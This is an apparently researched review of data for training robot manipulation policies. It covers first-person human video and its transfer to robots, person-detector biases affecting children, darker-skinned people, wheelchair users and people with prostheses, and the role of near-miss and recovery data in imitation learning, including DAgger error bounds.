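Care work would be the natural place to look for more recordings of people, because demonstrating feeding or dressing requires a person or at least a mannequin to receive the care. A mannequin gives the operator a body to work around, but it doesn't flinch, turn its head away or grab the spoon. Even a caregiving dataset would therefore need a note of who or what played the recipient.

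### Video from the wearer's point of view

People who film their own work with head-mounted cameras now far outnumber robot operators. Fortune reported that the startup Memories.ai was turning to gig workers for such videos, and that the company says three frontier AI laboratories are among its customers (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

The largest release of late 2026 is NVIDIA's Human-1M. O'Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that the company has published 100,000 hours from an internal collection of one million hours. The recordings combine first-person video, continuous head and hand tracking, and descriptions in words. O'Shei does not say how many people or places were recorded.

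The hundred robots that Tutor Intelligence runs could record 100,000 hours of teleoperated data in about four months if each worked eight hours a day and every hour were usable, so speed is not the main advantage of human video. O'Shei thinks that collecting this much teleoperated data would take decades, and at DROID's pace of 350 successful hours a year, it would take almost three centuries.

*Egocentric-100K* contains 100,405 hours of footage of manual labour, with an average of 7.06 hours per worker, which implies about 14,000 workers. Developers already train on such footage. NVIDIA pretrained its humanoid model GR00T 1.7 on about 32,000 hours of real demonstrations and first-person human video, along with 8,000 hours of simulation.

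*EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues) describes a smaller collection in more detail. It has 1,362 hours from 2,087 demonstrators in 240 scenes, an average of about 39 minutes per person. Some of it comes from university laboratories, where participants performed six set tasks such as folding a T-shirt or putting a cup on a saucer. Companies supplied the rest, which covers a much wider range of activities.

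For robot data, 2,087 people is a very large number, but all of them are demonstrators, and a head-mounted camera shows very little of the person wearing it. A video filmed by a tall man shows his hands and the view from his height, but not how he would look to a robot. Body tracking helps only a little. Lightwheel's *EgoStandard* has a planned 10,000 hours with full-body pose, but the pose is probably the wearer's, in which case it describes a body that the camera still doesn't show.

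First-person video could be more useful than robot data for showing how people act around others. Someone cooking in a family kitchen will sooner or later wait for a child to pass or hand over a plate. But these moments may not stay in the dataset. Punamiya and colleagues' industry partners told demonstrators to keep their hands visible, and only segments dense with manipulation passed manual checks. A person who stops and draws both hands back to let somebody through isn't manipulating anything, so that segment is likely to be removed.

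Privacy measures remove something too. Humaid's *EgoViz-120* (2026), a set of 120 hours, comes with every face blurred, including those of "anyone appearing in the background". This at least confirms that its makers expected bystanders. Blurring is a reasonable condition for publishing footage of people who never agreed to train a robot, but it also hides where they were looking, which is often the first sign that someone is about to reach for something. (Mopping floors makes up 47% of the hours, so the bystanders in this set may mostly be stepping over wet patches.)

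Punamiya and colleagues also tested how variety in people and in scenes affects a model's accuracy. One laboratory recorded 16 people working in 16 scenes, and the team trained models to predict their hand movements as they folded clothes. When the training data was fixed at two hours from a single scene, including more people reduced the error on a person the model had not seen. Training on more scenes reduced the error in unfamiliar scenes. The gains were partly additive, but adding people helped less when the data already covered many scenes.

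This fits the idea that variety helps mainly along the dimension that varies. But the test measured errors in predicting human movements and didn't involve a robot. The unfamiliar people were also new demonstrators, so the results don't show how a model would perform around an unfamiliar bystander.

### What carries over to a robot

The most direct evidence that robots can learn from such video comes from the company Physical Intelligence. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues started with the model π0.5 and treated people as one more type of robot. Participants wore a head camera and, in some recordings, a camera on each wrist. Software tracked 17 points on each hand, and the team converted the positions of the palm and two fingers into the kind of movement command a gripper receives.

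The researchers then fine-tuned the model on equal parts human video and robot demonstrations of the most similar task. Each test involved something that only the human video had shown. The four main tasks used only 14 hours of video in total.

| Task | Shown only in human video | Score without the video | Score with the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen used for the test | 32% | 71% |
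| Tidying a dresser | The home used for the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The scores measure slightly different things, such as complete successes for the spice rack and correctly sorted eggs for the cartons. In a fifth task, where the robot had to sort tools into a box and latch the lid, adding the video raised the score by 59 percentage points.

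Kareer and colleagues varied the robot data used for pretraining and found these gains from human video only once that data covered enough tasks, scenes and types of robot. Without robot pretraining, images of human hands and robot arms produced clearly separate patterns of activity in the network. The patterns overlapped more as the pretraining became more diverse, presumably because the model had come to represent the two as versions of the same thing.

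Punamiya and colleagues found a related condition in tests that combined robot and human examples at every training step. Human data improved performance by up to 30% on three robots in different laboratories. However, eight hours of varied human video did little without *aligned* data, meaning human recordings of the same task in the same setting as the robot's demonstrations. Two hours of aligned video were enough to make two hours of varied video useful, and the benefit grew as the team added more varied video.

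One robot got worse at packing groceries. Punamiya and colleagues suspect that its build forced the operators to use movements that differed from those in the human videos. If so, more footage of people might not have helped.

Scale seems to matter as well. *EgoScale* (2026) describes a VLA trained on 20,854 hours of first-person video, and each doubling of the hours lowered the error on held-out examples by about the same amount. Human video can also help a robot learn from its own attempts. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to train models that suggest corrections after a failure, and success across seven tasks rose from 40% to 81%.

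This kind of video is most likely to close gaps in coverage of unfamiliar homes and objects, because Kareer and colleagues tested both and found clear gains. It may also teach robots to combine familiar movements in new ways, as the egg and toolbox tasks suggest. In all five tasks, the robot data already contained the basic movements, and the video showed where or how to use them.

Moving out of someone's way might work similarly. A robot's demonstrations contain many movements away from objects, and the model could learn when to make one from a video of a cook pulling back from a child's hand. This is a guess, since none of the five tasks required the robot to respond to a person. Punamiya and colleagues' results suggest that the model would also need some aligned recordings, in which people and robots give way in the same setting. The videos would also have to show the cue, which they wouldn't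 if a cook heard a child coming and stepped aside without looking.

Human habits may be the wrong ones for a robot to copy. People in a busy kitchen squeeze past each other and bump elbows, usually without harm. A robot arm that kept the same distances could hurt someone, because it is hard and may not detect the contact in time. People also give way by leaning or stepping back, which an arm bolted to a table can't do.

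A robot handing someone a cup has to let go at the right moment, which is hard to learn from human video. Kareer and colleagues did not extract gripper commands from their human videos because it is difficult to estimate how open a hand is while it holds something, so their model learned when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone. Video also doesn't record touch, as O'Shei notes, and a person handing over a full cup relies on feeling the recipient take its weight. With Kareer and colleagues' method, thousands of hours of video of people passing cups could show a robot where to hold the cup out, but it would still need demonstrations on a robot with a recipient to learn when to release it.

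## Unusual bodies, ages and postures

A robot that hands someone a cup, or moves out of their way, has to find that person in its camera images. Machines may do this less well for some people, perhaps because the training images contain few people like them. Most of the evidence comes from *person detectors*, programs that draw a box around each person in an image, and much of it from street scenes recorded for self-driving cars. A search found no comparable measurements on VLAs by the age, disability or posture of the person near the robot.

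A VLA maps images directly to movements without drawing bounding boxes. The detector results apply to it only if its backbone also represents the same people poorly and this changes what the arm does. The arm's movements might not change, because a policy could avoid a wheelchair user's knees as it would a crate, without identifying them as knees. The viewing conditions also have to be similar. A distant pedestrian may be 60 pixels tall, whereas someone beside a robot arm can fill the image or appear only as a forearm.

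The results apply more directly to robots that run a separate person detector, for example to slow the arm when someone comes close. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) reviews audits in which the person detectors of social robots were more likely to miss children, women and darker-skinned people. It also describes a test of a robot system that used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The system identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. CLIP is more similar to a VLA's backbone than a pedestrian detector is, because CLIP and the backbone both learned from images and text.

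### Age and skin tone

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from vehicle cameras. Two annotators labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult and as male or female, leaving out anyone who was mostly hidden or less than 50 pixels tall. A person counted as found if the overlap between the detector's box and the annotators' box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. The *miss rate* is the share of people a detector failed to find.

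On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. The miss rate for children was 20.14 percentage points higher, or 85% higher in relative terms. Li and colleagues report the percentage-point difference as "20.14% higher".

The average also mixes good detectors with poor ones. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, a fivefold difference, while CSP missed 37.7% and 50.4%. The two detectors with the lowest overall miss rates had the highest ratios of child to adult miss rates. These percentages come from older detectors, such as CSP from 2019, and don't show how often a current system would miss a child.

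On average, the detectors missed light-skinned people more often than dark-skinned people, by 0.44 percentage points overall and 3.16 points at night. Neither gap was statistically significant, and the direction varied by detector. RetinaNet missed light-skinned people more often by 3.9 points, while CSP missed dark-skinned people more often by 3.4. All the skin-tone labels came from one American dataset, with 789 dark-skinned pedestrians.

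Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) found a gap in the opposite direction using *FACET*, a collection of 32,000 images that researchers at Meta built for testing vision models. Annotators rated skin tone on a ten-step scale. A Faster R-CNN detector found 98.4% of people with the lightest skin and 96.5% of those with the darkest, so the miss rate more than doubled, from 1.6% to 3.5%. When the predicted and annotated boxes had to overlap by at least 75%, the detector found 85.0% and 80.4%.

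The different scales may explain part of the disagreement. In FACET, the share of people found at the looser threshold hardly changes over the eight lightest steps and then drops over the two darkest. Li and colleagues' labels had only two categories, light and dark, which could hide such a drop. The photographs and most of the detectors also differed, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

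Gustafson and colleagues also examined skin tone and hair type together. Among people with dreadlocks, the detector found about 98% of both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people at the looser threshold. At the stricter one, it found 94.8% of the lighter-skinned people but only 85.7% of the darker-skinned people. The detector misplaced the box more often around darker-skinned people, and a robot that relied on a misplaced box to keep its distance could come too close to someone it had detected.

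Older people have received less attention than children. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) report that vision models performed worse on older people. Unusually, the dataset's 1,981 subjects agreed to take part and the main participants described themselves, so nobody had to guess their ages from photographs. However, the ages run from 18 to 75, which leaves out children and many of the people a care-home robot would meet.

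### Posture and hidden legs

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, studied how a pedestrian's posture affects detection. They used images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities, with labels for the positions of 17 joints. A program used these labels to work out whether each person's legs were together or apart and whether an elbow was bent. The dataset already recorded which way each person faced. They ran eight detectors on the same images. Three were versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector from 2025.

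A detector gives each box a confidence score, and its user sets the minimum score to accept. With the minimum set at 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart, 4.9 points higher for straight elbows than for bent ones, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind.

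Hidden joints made a much larger difference. When an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, the miss rate was 21.1 points higher on average than when the same joint was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 points for the eyes, ears and nose. This could matter for indoor robots, because a camera on a tabletop arm rarely sees the legs of someone across the table, and a blanket can hide the legs of someone in bed.

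To check whether distance explained the results, Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, about half of the total. Every gap stayed in the same direction, and the average posture gaps changed by less than 1.5 points. Small size is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the posture gaps, although the control is coarse because people above 110 pixels still vary a lot in size.

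The confidence threshold for detection affects the miss rate more than any of these postures does. The smallest YOLOv12 model missed 5.9% of pedestrians when every predicted box counted as a detection, and 62.0% when boxes scoring below 0.75 were excluded. A robot that only slows down when it detects someone could use a low threshold and accept more false alarms.

### Rival explanations

A detector may miss children because its training data contains few of them, or because they take up fewer pixels than adults. Li and colleagues found that missed pedestrians and children both tend to have small bounding boxes, but they didn't compare children with adults of the same height in the image.

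Size alone could produce a gap as large as theirs. Suppose a detector misses 50% of small figures and 10% of large ones, whatever their age, and that 35% of adults and 85% of children appear small. Its miss rates would be

$$\text{adults: } 0.35\times 50\%+0.65\times 10\%=24\%$$

$$\text{children: } 0.85\times 50\%+0.15\times 10\%=44\%$$

These invented rates almost exactly match the measured averages, although the detector treats a child and an adult of the same size identically.

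If detectors miss children because they look small from a distance, the problem should shrink when a child stands beside a robot arm. But if the cause is too few children in the training data, a child could be hard to detect even at close range.

Low light is a third possibility. In Li and colleagues' tests, the miss rate for adults rose from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night, and for children from 41.3% to 63.2%, although the night images contained only about 70 children. Women's miss rate was almost the same as men's by day but 3.4 percentage points higher at night. A shortage of women photographed at night might explain this, but a general shortage of women in the training data wouldn't, because it should also raise their miss rate by day.

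The posture results are also hard to explain by scarcity alone. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' images, straight elbows were three times as common as bent ones, yet the detectors missed people with straight elbows more often. The detectors had trained on other images, however, where the proportions may differ. A person with straight arms, legs together or a side-on stance has a narrow outline, which detectors might more easily confuse with a post or a tree trunk, though neither study tested this.

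Li and colleagues checked whether an imbalance in their data had produced the age gap. They removed between 20% and 80% of the adults from the test images, and the gap persisted. But the detectors were already trained, so the check can't show how they would perform if trained on more images of children.

A better study could start by fitting a statistical model to every labelled person:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{miss})}{1-P(\text{miss})}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log h+\beta_2 d+\beta_3 o+\beta_4 c$$

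Here $h$ is the person's height in pixels, $d$ is how dark the image is, $o$ is the hidden share of the body, and $c$ is 1 for a child and 0 for an adult. $\beta_4$ measures the gap that remains between a child and an adult who match on the other three variables. If it is close to zero, size, light and occlusion account for the gap. If not, the remaining gap could be due to a scarcity of children in the training data, but children's proportions might also be harder to recognise however many examples a detector has seen.

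Telling these explanations apart requires changing the training data. A developer could train several copies of a detector on the same number of images, with more children in each successive set, and test every copy on the same photographs. If scarcity is the cause, the miss rate for children should fall as the number of children in the training set rises, even for children who are large in the image and well lit.

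Khoshkdahan and colleagues' results include a rough version of such an experiment, a comparison of a YOLOv12 model before and after fine-tuning on street images. At the highest confidence threshold, fine-tuning reduced the gap for people with their legs together from 12.6 to 6.8 points but widened the gap between side and back views from 7.7 to 11.5. Training data therefore affects whom a detector misses, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity because the new images differed from the old ones in many ways.

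### WheelPose

*WheelPose* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024) reports a cleaner test with wheelchair users. The test measured both person detection and *pose estimation*, which locates a person's joints in an image.

Recordings of human movement rarely include wheelchair users. Huang and colleagues cite a survey of 704 open movement datasets, none of which included disabled people playing sports, making art or doing everyday tasks. Participants often have to travel to a studio and move around its motion-capture equipment, which can be hard in a wheelchair. Some of the poses researchers usually record could also be difficult or dangerous for people with motor impairments.

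The team made synthetic images. They took 100 movements from a public motion-capture collection, leaving out those with a lot of walking or other leg movement. They described each movement in words and used a generative model to produce a second version of it. In both sets, they fixed the digital figure's legs to a wheelchair and added small random rotations at the joints so the legs weren't completely still.

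A game engine then placed the figures in scenes with random lighting, camera angles, backgrounds and obstructions. The engine stores the position of every joint, so it could label even joints hidden behind the wheelchair. An ordinary desktop computer took about 12 hours to produce 70,000 images.

Thirteen wheelchair users watched the movements and rated each one on how difficult it was for them and how often they did it. The team used the ratings to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of the generated movements from some versions of the dataset.

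Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on each version and tested it on 2,464 real images of wheelchair users from YouTube videos. The scores below are mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. Finding people or joints raises the score, while false detections and poor placement lower it.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Detection | Pose |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 35.2 | 63.1 |
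| Synthetic people without wheelchairs | 31.0 | 53.3 |
| Synthetic wheelchair users, basic version | 68.7 | 65.2 |
| Basic version with more varied human figures | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| Basic version with generated movements | 69.0 | 64.8 |
| ... with a random 10% of movements removed | 69.0 | 65.2 |
| ... with the lowest-rated 10% removed | 69.4 | 65.5 |
| Basic version with rendered home interiors | 69.8 | 66.6 |
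| Basic version with photographs as backgrounds | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Varied figures, home interiors, generated movements | 69.7 | 67.5 |
| ... with the lowest-rated 10% removed | 69.6 | 68.0 |

The second row is the most informative about scarcity. Its images used the same kind of digital figures and backgrounds as the basic version, but showed able-bodied people without wheelchairs. Fine-tuning on them made the model worse at both tasks, so the gains in the other rows required examples of wheelchair users, not just more synthetic people.

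The detection score nearly doubled, and much of the improvement came from placing boxes more accurately around people. For the final version in the table, the score rose from 71.5 to 90.8 at the looser overlap threshold and from 28.5 to 82.8 at the stricter one, so the near doubling doesn't mean that the model found twice as many people. The original model often drew boxes that cut off part of the person's body, which could be dangerous if a robot used the box to plan a path past someone's feet.

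Pose estimation improved less overall, and unevenly. The fine-tuned model located ankles 76% more often than the original did, but hips 19% less often. The wheelchair hides much of the hip area, and some of the measured error may also come from differences in how hips were labelled. Human annotators often place the hip higher than the anatomical joint, and when Huang and colleagues raised the hip labels in their synthetic images by about 9 centimetres, the model's predictions moved too.

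The digital figures all had four limbs and kept their feet on the footrest. When the fine-tuned model saw a wheelchair user without lower legs, it drew legs where they would usually be. It also detected people in empty wheelchairs. A robot that stopped for an empty wheelchair would only waste time, but a robot helping with a transfer could plan its movements around legs that aren't there.

All thirteen raters had spinal cord injuries, so their judgements may not apply to people who use wheelchairs for other reasons. Two other wheelchair users, who both had artificial legs, told the team that a digital skeleton should match the user's own body. One of them wanted users to be able to choose whether the skeleton included the artificial limb.

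### Prostheses and mobility aids

Later work has addressed missing limbs. *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with an existing dataset of people with limb differences, in which prosthetic elbows made up only 0.19% of the elbow labels. A web search produced just 1,807 new images. The team set aside 437 for testing and used an AI image editor to make new versions of the rest, with different poses or more of the body in view. After people checked the results and removed faulty ones, prosthetic elbows made up 5.81% of the labels.

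Standard pose datasets use the same set of joints for every body, so a model trained on one may place a biological wrist on a metal device. Qi and colleagues also label each limb joint as biological, prosthetic or absent, and penalise combinations that can't occur on one limb. This improved the classification of rare prosthetic joints by 2% to 6%. The distinction could matter in a handover, because a robot that releases a cup where it wrongly detects a hand will drop it.

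*Human Pose Estimation in Trampoline Gymnastics* (2026) still describes the coverage of wheelchair users in standard pose datasets as inadequate. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026), every model recognised powered chairs less reliably than manual ones, though the test set had only 47 images of powered chairs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The paper also warns that a classifier with a fixed list of categories can misclassify a mobility aid that isn't on the list with high confidence.

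*Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 17,000 images from hospitals and other indoor settings, including images of people with crutches, people with walking frames, and people pushing someone else in a wheelchair. These settings are closer to a care robot's surroundings than streets are. The images could improve a separate person detector, but they include no robot actions, so a policy can't learn from them to leave room for a walking frame.

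### Lying down, being dressed and being lifted

Pedestrian datasets mostly show people standing or walking, while a care robot would also meet people lying in bed or on the floor. *SAFER-Activities* (2026) presents a dataset of falls and everyday activities that includes wheelchair users. In the wheelchair images, the knees, ankles and head were the hardest points for several standard pose models to locate, probably because these points were partly hidden. The images were taken in a laboratory with little variety in lighting or camera angle, so the models may do worse in a dim bedroom.

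Dressing and lifting are probably harder still. Clothing covers the joints, a carer's arms cross the other person's body, and a detector could mistake the two people for one. Synthetic data doesn't automatically fill this gap. One of the wheelchair users who rated the WheelPose movements pointed out that they didn't include putting on lower-body clothes, an everyday activity that a robot might be asked to help with.

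The search found no measurements of VLAs in any of these situations. Song and colleagues tested their policies with new clothing and body shapes, but they acknowledge that the range of body silhouettes in their data is limited. Evidence from detectors gives reason to expect problems when a person's legs are hidden or their body is unlike those in the training images, but it can't show how large those problems would be or whether a VLA would have them.

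Researchers could measure whether the robot keeps the same distance from different people without knowing how the VLA represents them. They could have standing and seated adults of different ages and with different disabilities reach into the robot's workspace along the same path, and record how close the arm comes to each person. Using realistic mannequins in place of children and frail people would be safer. If the arm kept 20 centimetres from a standing adult's hand but only 5 centimetres from the hand of someone in a wheelchair, the difference would be a safety problem whatever its cause.

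## Near misses, failures and recoveries

If a robot arm passes 5 centimetres from someone's hand and then puts a cup in the right place, most developers would file the recording as a success, because the robot completed the task and hurt nobody. Safety engineers would call it a near miss, and their vocabulary is useful for describing what demonstrations leave out.

### Sorting four events

The IEC, which writes international electrical standards, defines a *hazard* as a "potential source of harm". The European Union Agency for Railways' *Incident* quotes ISO 45001, the international standard on safety at work, which defines an *incident* as any occurrence at work that injures or could injure someone. A *near miss* is an incident that could have injured someone but didn't.

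A *failure* occurs when a robot simply gets its task wrong. A *recovery* is the movement that takes the robot from a failure or a dangerous position back to a state from which it can safely continue.

| Event | What it is | Would a check of task success reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A cup drops from the gripper | Failure, and also a near miss if it just misses someone's foot | Usually |
| A person pulls a hand away just in time | Near miss, averted by the person | No |
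| An arm stops just short of a person | Near miss, averted by the robot | Only if the arm never resumes |
| A knife lies at the edge of a table | Hazard | Not if the task was to put the knife on the table |

A recording contains a near miss if the robot arm nearly hits someone, and also a recovery if the arm then backs away, waits and finishes the job. An arm that stops short of the cup it was meant to grasp has failed without a near miss. An arm that slows down in good time, well away from anyone, is operating normally.

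A robot can complete a task unsafely, or fail at it without doing anything unsafe. In *SafeCasa* (2026), a VLA did six pick-and-place tasks in simulated kitchens, and most of its unsafe runs involved a drop or a collision. Some dropped objects landed in the target area, so those runs counted as successes. The resulting dataset therefore labels success and safety separately, and includes runs that were successful but unsafe.

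Near misses with people are harder to label, because somebody has to decide how close is too close. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq et al. (2026) marked a frame in one set of robot recordings as unsafe if the robot touched something or came within 0.6 metres of a pedestrian. For two other sets, the limits were 0.35 and 0.5 metres. None of these limits would work for a handover, where the gripper and the hand are supposed to meet.

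### Why demonstrations lack them

Skilled operators rarely come close to hitting anyone, and they also make fewer mistakes of other kinds. Ye and colleagues found that developers often discard the failed and near-failed episodes that do occur, or label them only coarsely.

Inspectors for *RoboMIND* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a large dataset recorded with four kinds of robot, review the videos frame by frame or in slow motion. They reject an episode if the arm touches objects unnecessarily, if the gripper collides with something before a grasp, or if it grasps again after a failed attempt. They would therefore reject an episode in which the operator misses a mug, opens the gripper and tries again, even though it shows how to recover from a missed grasp.

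The inspectors' concern is reasonable, since a policy that copied the whole episode might also learn to miss the mug first. *RePO-VLA* (2026) describes a compromise in which the movements that led to the failure are cut and only the correction is kept. When the amount of this kind of data doubled, a robot's success rate at folding a towel rose from 30% to 60%, and it reached 70% when the amount doubled again.

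Recording danger to people raises a different problem, because someone has to be put at risk. *LiHRA* (2025) used an actor who agreed to be hit by a robot arm. The actor took boxes from the arm, polished boxes that it held out, and stood beside it looking away. Each scene has a safe version and one that ends in a collision, which the actor was to play as a complete accident. An adult can agree to that under controlled conditions, but nobody could responsibly repeat it with a toddler or with an arm at full speed. Expecting a blow may also change how a person moves.

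It is easier to stage the moment before contact, as Song and colleagues did when their operators pulled the arms back from a person.

### From a small error to a large one

Missing recovery demonstrations matter more for imitation learning than missing data does for most kinds of machine learning, because a policy's output determines its next input. Suppose operators always bring the gripper to a mug from straight ahead. The trained policy will eventually be slightly off, perhaps 2 centimetres to the left. The wrist camera then shows the mug at an angle that no recording contains, so the next movement is more likely to be wrong, and the image after that may differ even more from the recordings.

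Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classical limit on the damage, which two of them had proved earlier. Let $T$ be the number of steps in the task, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy makes a mistake at any one step, measured in states that the expert visited. The chance that it has made at least one mistake by step $t$ is then at most $t\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the policy never finds its way back after its first mistake and gets every later step wrong too. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

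$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\varepsilon=\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

This sum assumes the same error rate at every step. If all the mistakes fall on the first step instead, an average rate of $\varepsilon$ means a chance of $T\varepsilon$ of going wrong immediately and staying wrong for all $T$ steps. That gives the published bound:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1, $\pi$ is the trained policy, and $\pi^{*}$ is the expert.

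A 17-second DROID episode at 15 commands a second has 255 steps. If a policy made one mistake per thousand steps and mistakes had no knock-on effects, it would make a mistake in roughly one in four episodes. In the worst case, where every step after a mistake is also wrong, it would average up to about 33 wrong steps per episode, and up to about 130 for a task twice as long.

Real arms usually do better than this, because a mug still looks much the same when the arm has drifted 2 centimetres to the left. But the same drift can bring the arm closer to someone's elbow than any operator would have taken it, and no recording shows how to move away from there.

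### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. Developers train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations and let it run. The expert then supplies the right action for each state the policy reached. Developers add these examples to the dataset, retrain on the full dataset, and repeat. Over several rounds, the dataset fills with the states the policy tends to reach.

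For DAgger, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that a single policy could achieve on the states gathered over $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ stands for an amount that doesn't grow with the length of the task. The important quantity is $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can put things right within a few steps, $u$ is small, and the cost of errors grows in proportion to $T$ instead of its square. Otherwise $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears. An expert can easily correct a gripper that is 2 centimetres off, but cannot undo a crushed finger.

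Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where crashes do no physical damage. DAgger requires running a flawed policy, which can cause damage on a real arm, so operators often watch and take over only when something goes wrong. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes this method for folding clothes, where the takeovers supply corrections for crooked cloth and incomplete grasps. Takeovers also become less frequent as the policy improves, so their rate shows whether more corrections are worth collecting.

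*DreamVLA* (2026) reports a comparison that separates the effect of corrections from the effect of extra data, using a simulated humanoid and four tasks. After three rounds of DAgger, the success rates were 54%, 60%, 69% and 18%. A policy trained on the same number of episodes, all ordinary successes, scored 0%, 54%, 57% and 0%. With 100 trials per task, the 54-point gap on the first task is too large to be chance, though the six-point gap on the second could easily be.

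*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran DAgger on real robots at four workstations at once. Average success over four tasks rose from 23.8% to 77.5%. Adding separate recovery skills, such as pushing down a ring that had caught on the tip of its peg, raised it to 87.5%. On one task, the human intervention rate fell from 87.5% to zero over four rounds. Some of this improvement may come from having more data, but together with the *DreamVLA* comparison, these results are good evidence that robots learn something from recoveries that they don't learn from successes.

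### What later theory changed

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that the performance lost to errors can be limited to growth in proportion to the task length $T$, rather than its square, without extra rounds of corrections. The result holds for behaviour cloning with the logarithmic objective that developers commonly use, if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the network can represent the expert's behaviour, and the same network acts at every step. Under these conditions, DAgger has no general advantage unless the problem has further helpful structure.

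This analysis doesn't fit a robot arm well, because it requires the policy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is possible for words or chess moves, but joint angles are continuous, so every output is off by a little. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that errors can then grow exponentially with task length, even in physical systems where disturbances normally die out. For example, a deviation that grows by 1% at every step would be about 13 times its original size after 255 steps and about 160 times after 510.

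Their result for such stable systems applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state and choose one action at a time. Most current VLAs predict chunks of actions, and many sample them from a range of possibilities. Either practice can avoid the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why chunks help. A slightly wrong policy that reacts to every new image can amplify its own errors. While a chunk plays out, the policy isn't reacting, and the low-level controller damps the deviation as it pulls the arm towards each target position. The theory doesn't account for the risk that the robot will ignore a person's hand during a chunk.

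For systems that are not stable on their own, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random disturbances while the expert performs the task, so that the recordings include recoveries. They prove that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially, without repeated rounds of expert corrections. In their simulated tests, adding simple noise did as well as DAgger, which uses such corrections, on one task and better on another.

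They call for a stronger notion of coverage, in which the data spreads out around the expert's path and so would cover the robot's own errors. But perturbing the robot's arm in an empty kitchen will never record a person reaching for the salt. DAgger would record this only if people were present while the policy ran.

### The curse of rarity

Even with people present, the worst events may be very rare. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that this rarity is the main obstacle to safe self-driving. A car as safe as a human driver would travel about 100 million miles for each fatal crash, and almost everything it recorded would be uneventful.

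Their argument is about how networks learn. At each training step, every example in a batch pushes the network's adjustable numbers in some direction, and the network moves by the average push. Suppose that only a share $\rho$ of the examples is safety-critical. The ordinary ones carry no information about safety, so their pushes cancel out on average, but in any actual batch they add noise. Now set the pushes of the ordinary examples to zero. The average still points the right way, and if individual pushes are about equally large in both groups, the noise falls sharply:

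$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{all examples})\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{critical examples only})$$

When only one example in a million is critical, keeping the ordinary examples makes the variance at least a million times higher, which obscures the signal about safety. Liu and Feng add that the critical examples have to include near misses as well as crashes. A network trained only on crashes could not learn how to avoid them.

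*Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to other machines, including robots that might tip over. The data had more than 10,000 ordinary samples for every critical one. The tests used simulations of a moon lander and a two-legged walker, so they don't show how far the curse applies to a robot arm in a kitchen.

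Failures such as dropped objects can be common. The policy that Liu and colleagues started with succeeded in only 23.8% of runs. Developers can also make object hazards common on purpose. *WAtcher* (2026) describes tests on a real arm with a bottle in its path, a cup near the edge of the table, or an approach that was too low. Without a safeguard, the policy got into trouble in 43 of 60 trials.

Examples of people in the way are rarer, but often not as rare as fatal crashes. In the hypothetical kitchen from earlier, where someone reaches across the counter 1% of the time, $1/\rho$ is 100. That is a nuisance a developer could reduce by showing the network those examples more often. An arm nearly striking someone in the face might be a one-in-a-million event, and then the argument applies in full.

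The mathematics also needs some care, because Liu and Feng expect examples to produce equally large gradients mainly at the start of training, when the network's weights are still random. Once the network has learned the ordinary examples, they presumably produce only small gradients, so an unusual one would stand out more. Liu and Feng's objective also penalises crashes, whereas behaviour cloning would learn to copy a recorded collision and so needs examples of near misses with a good response.

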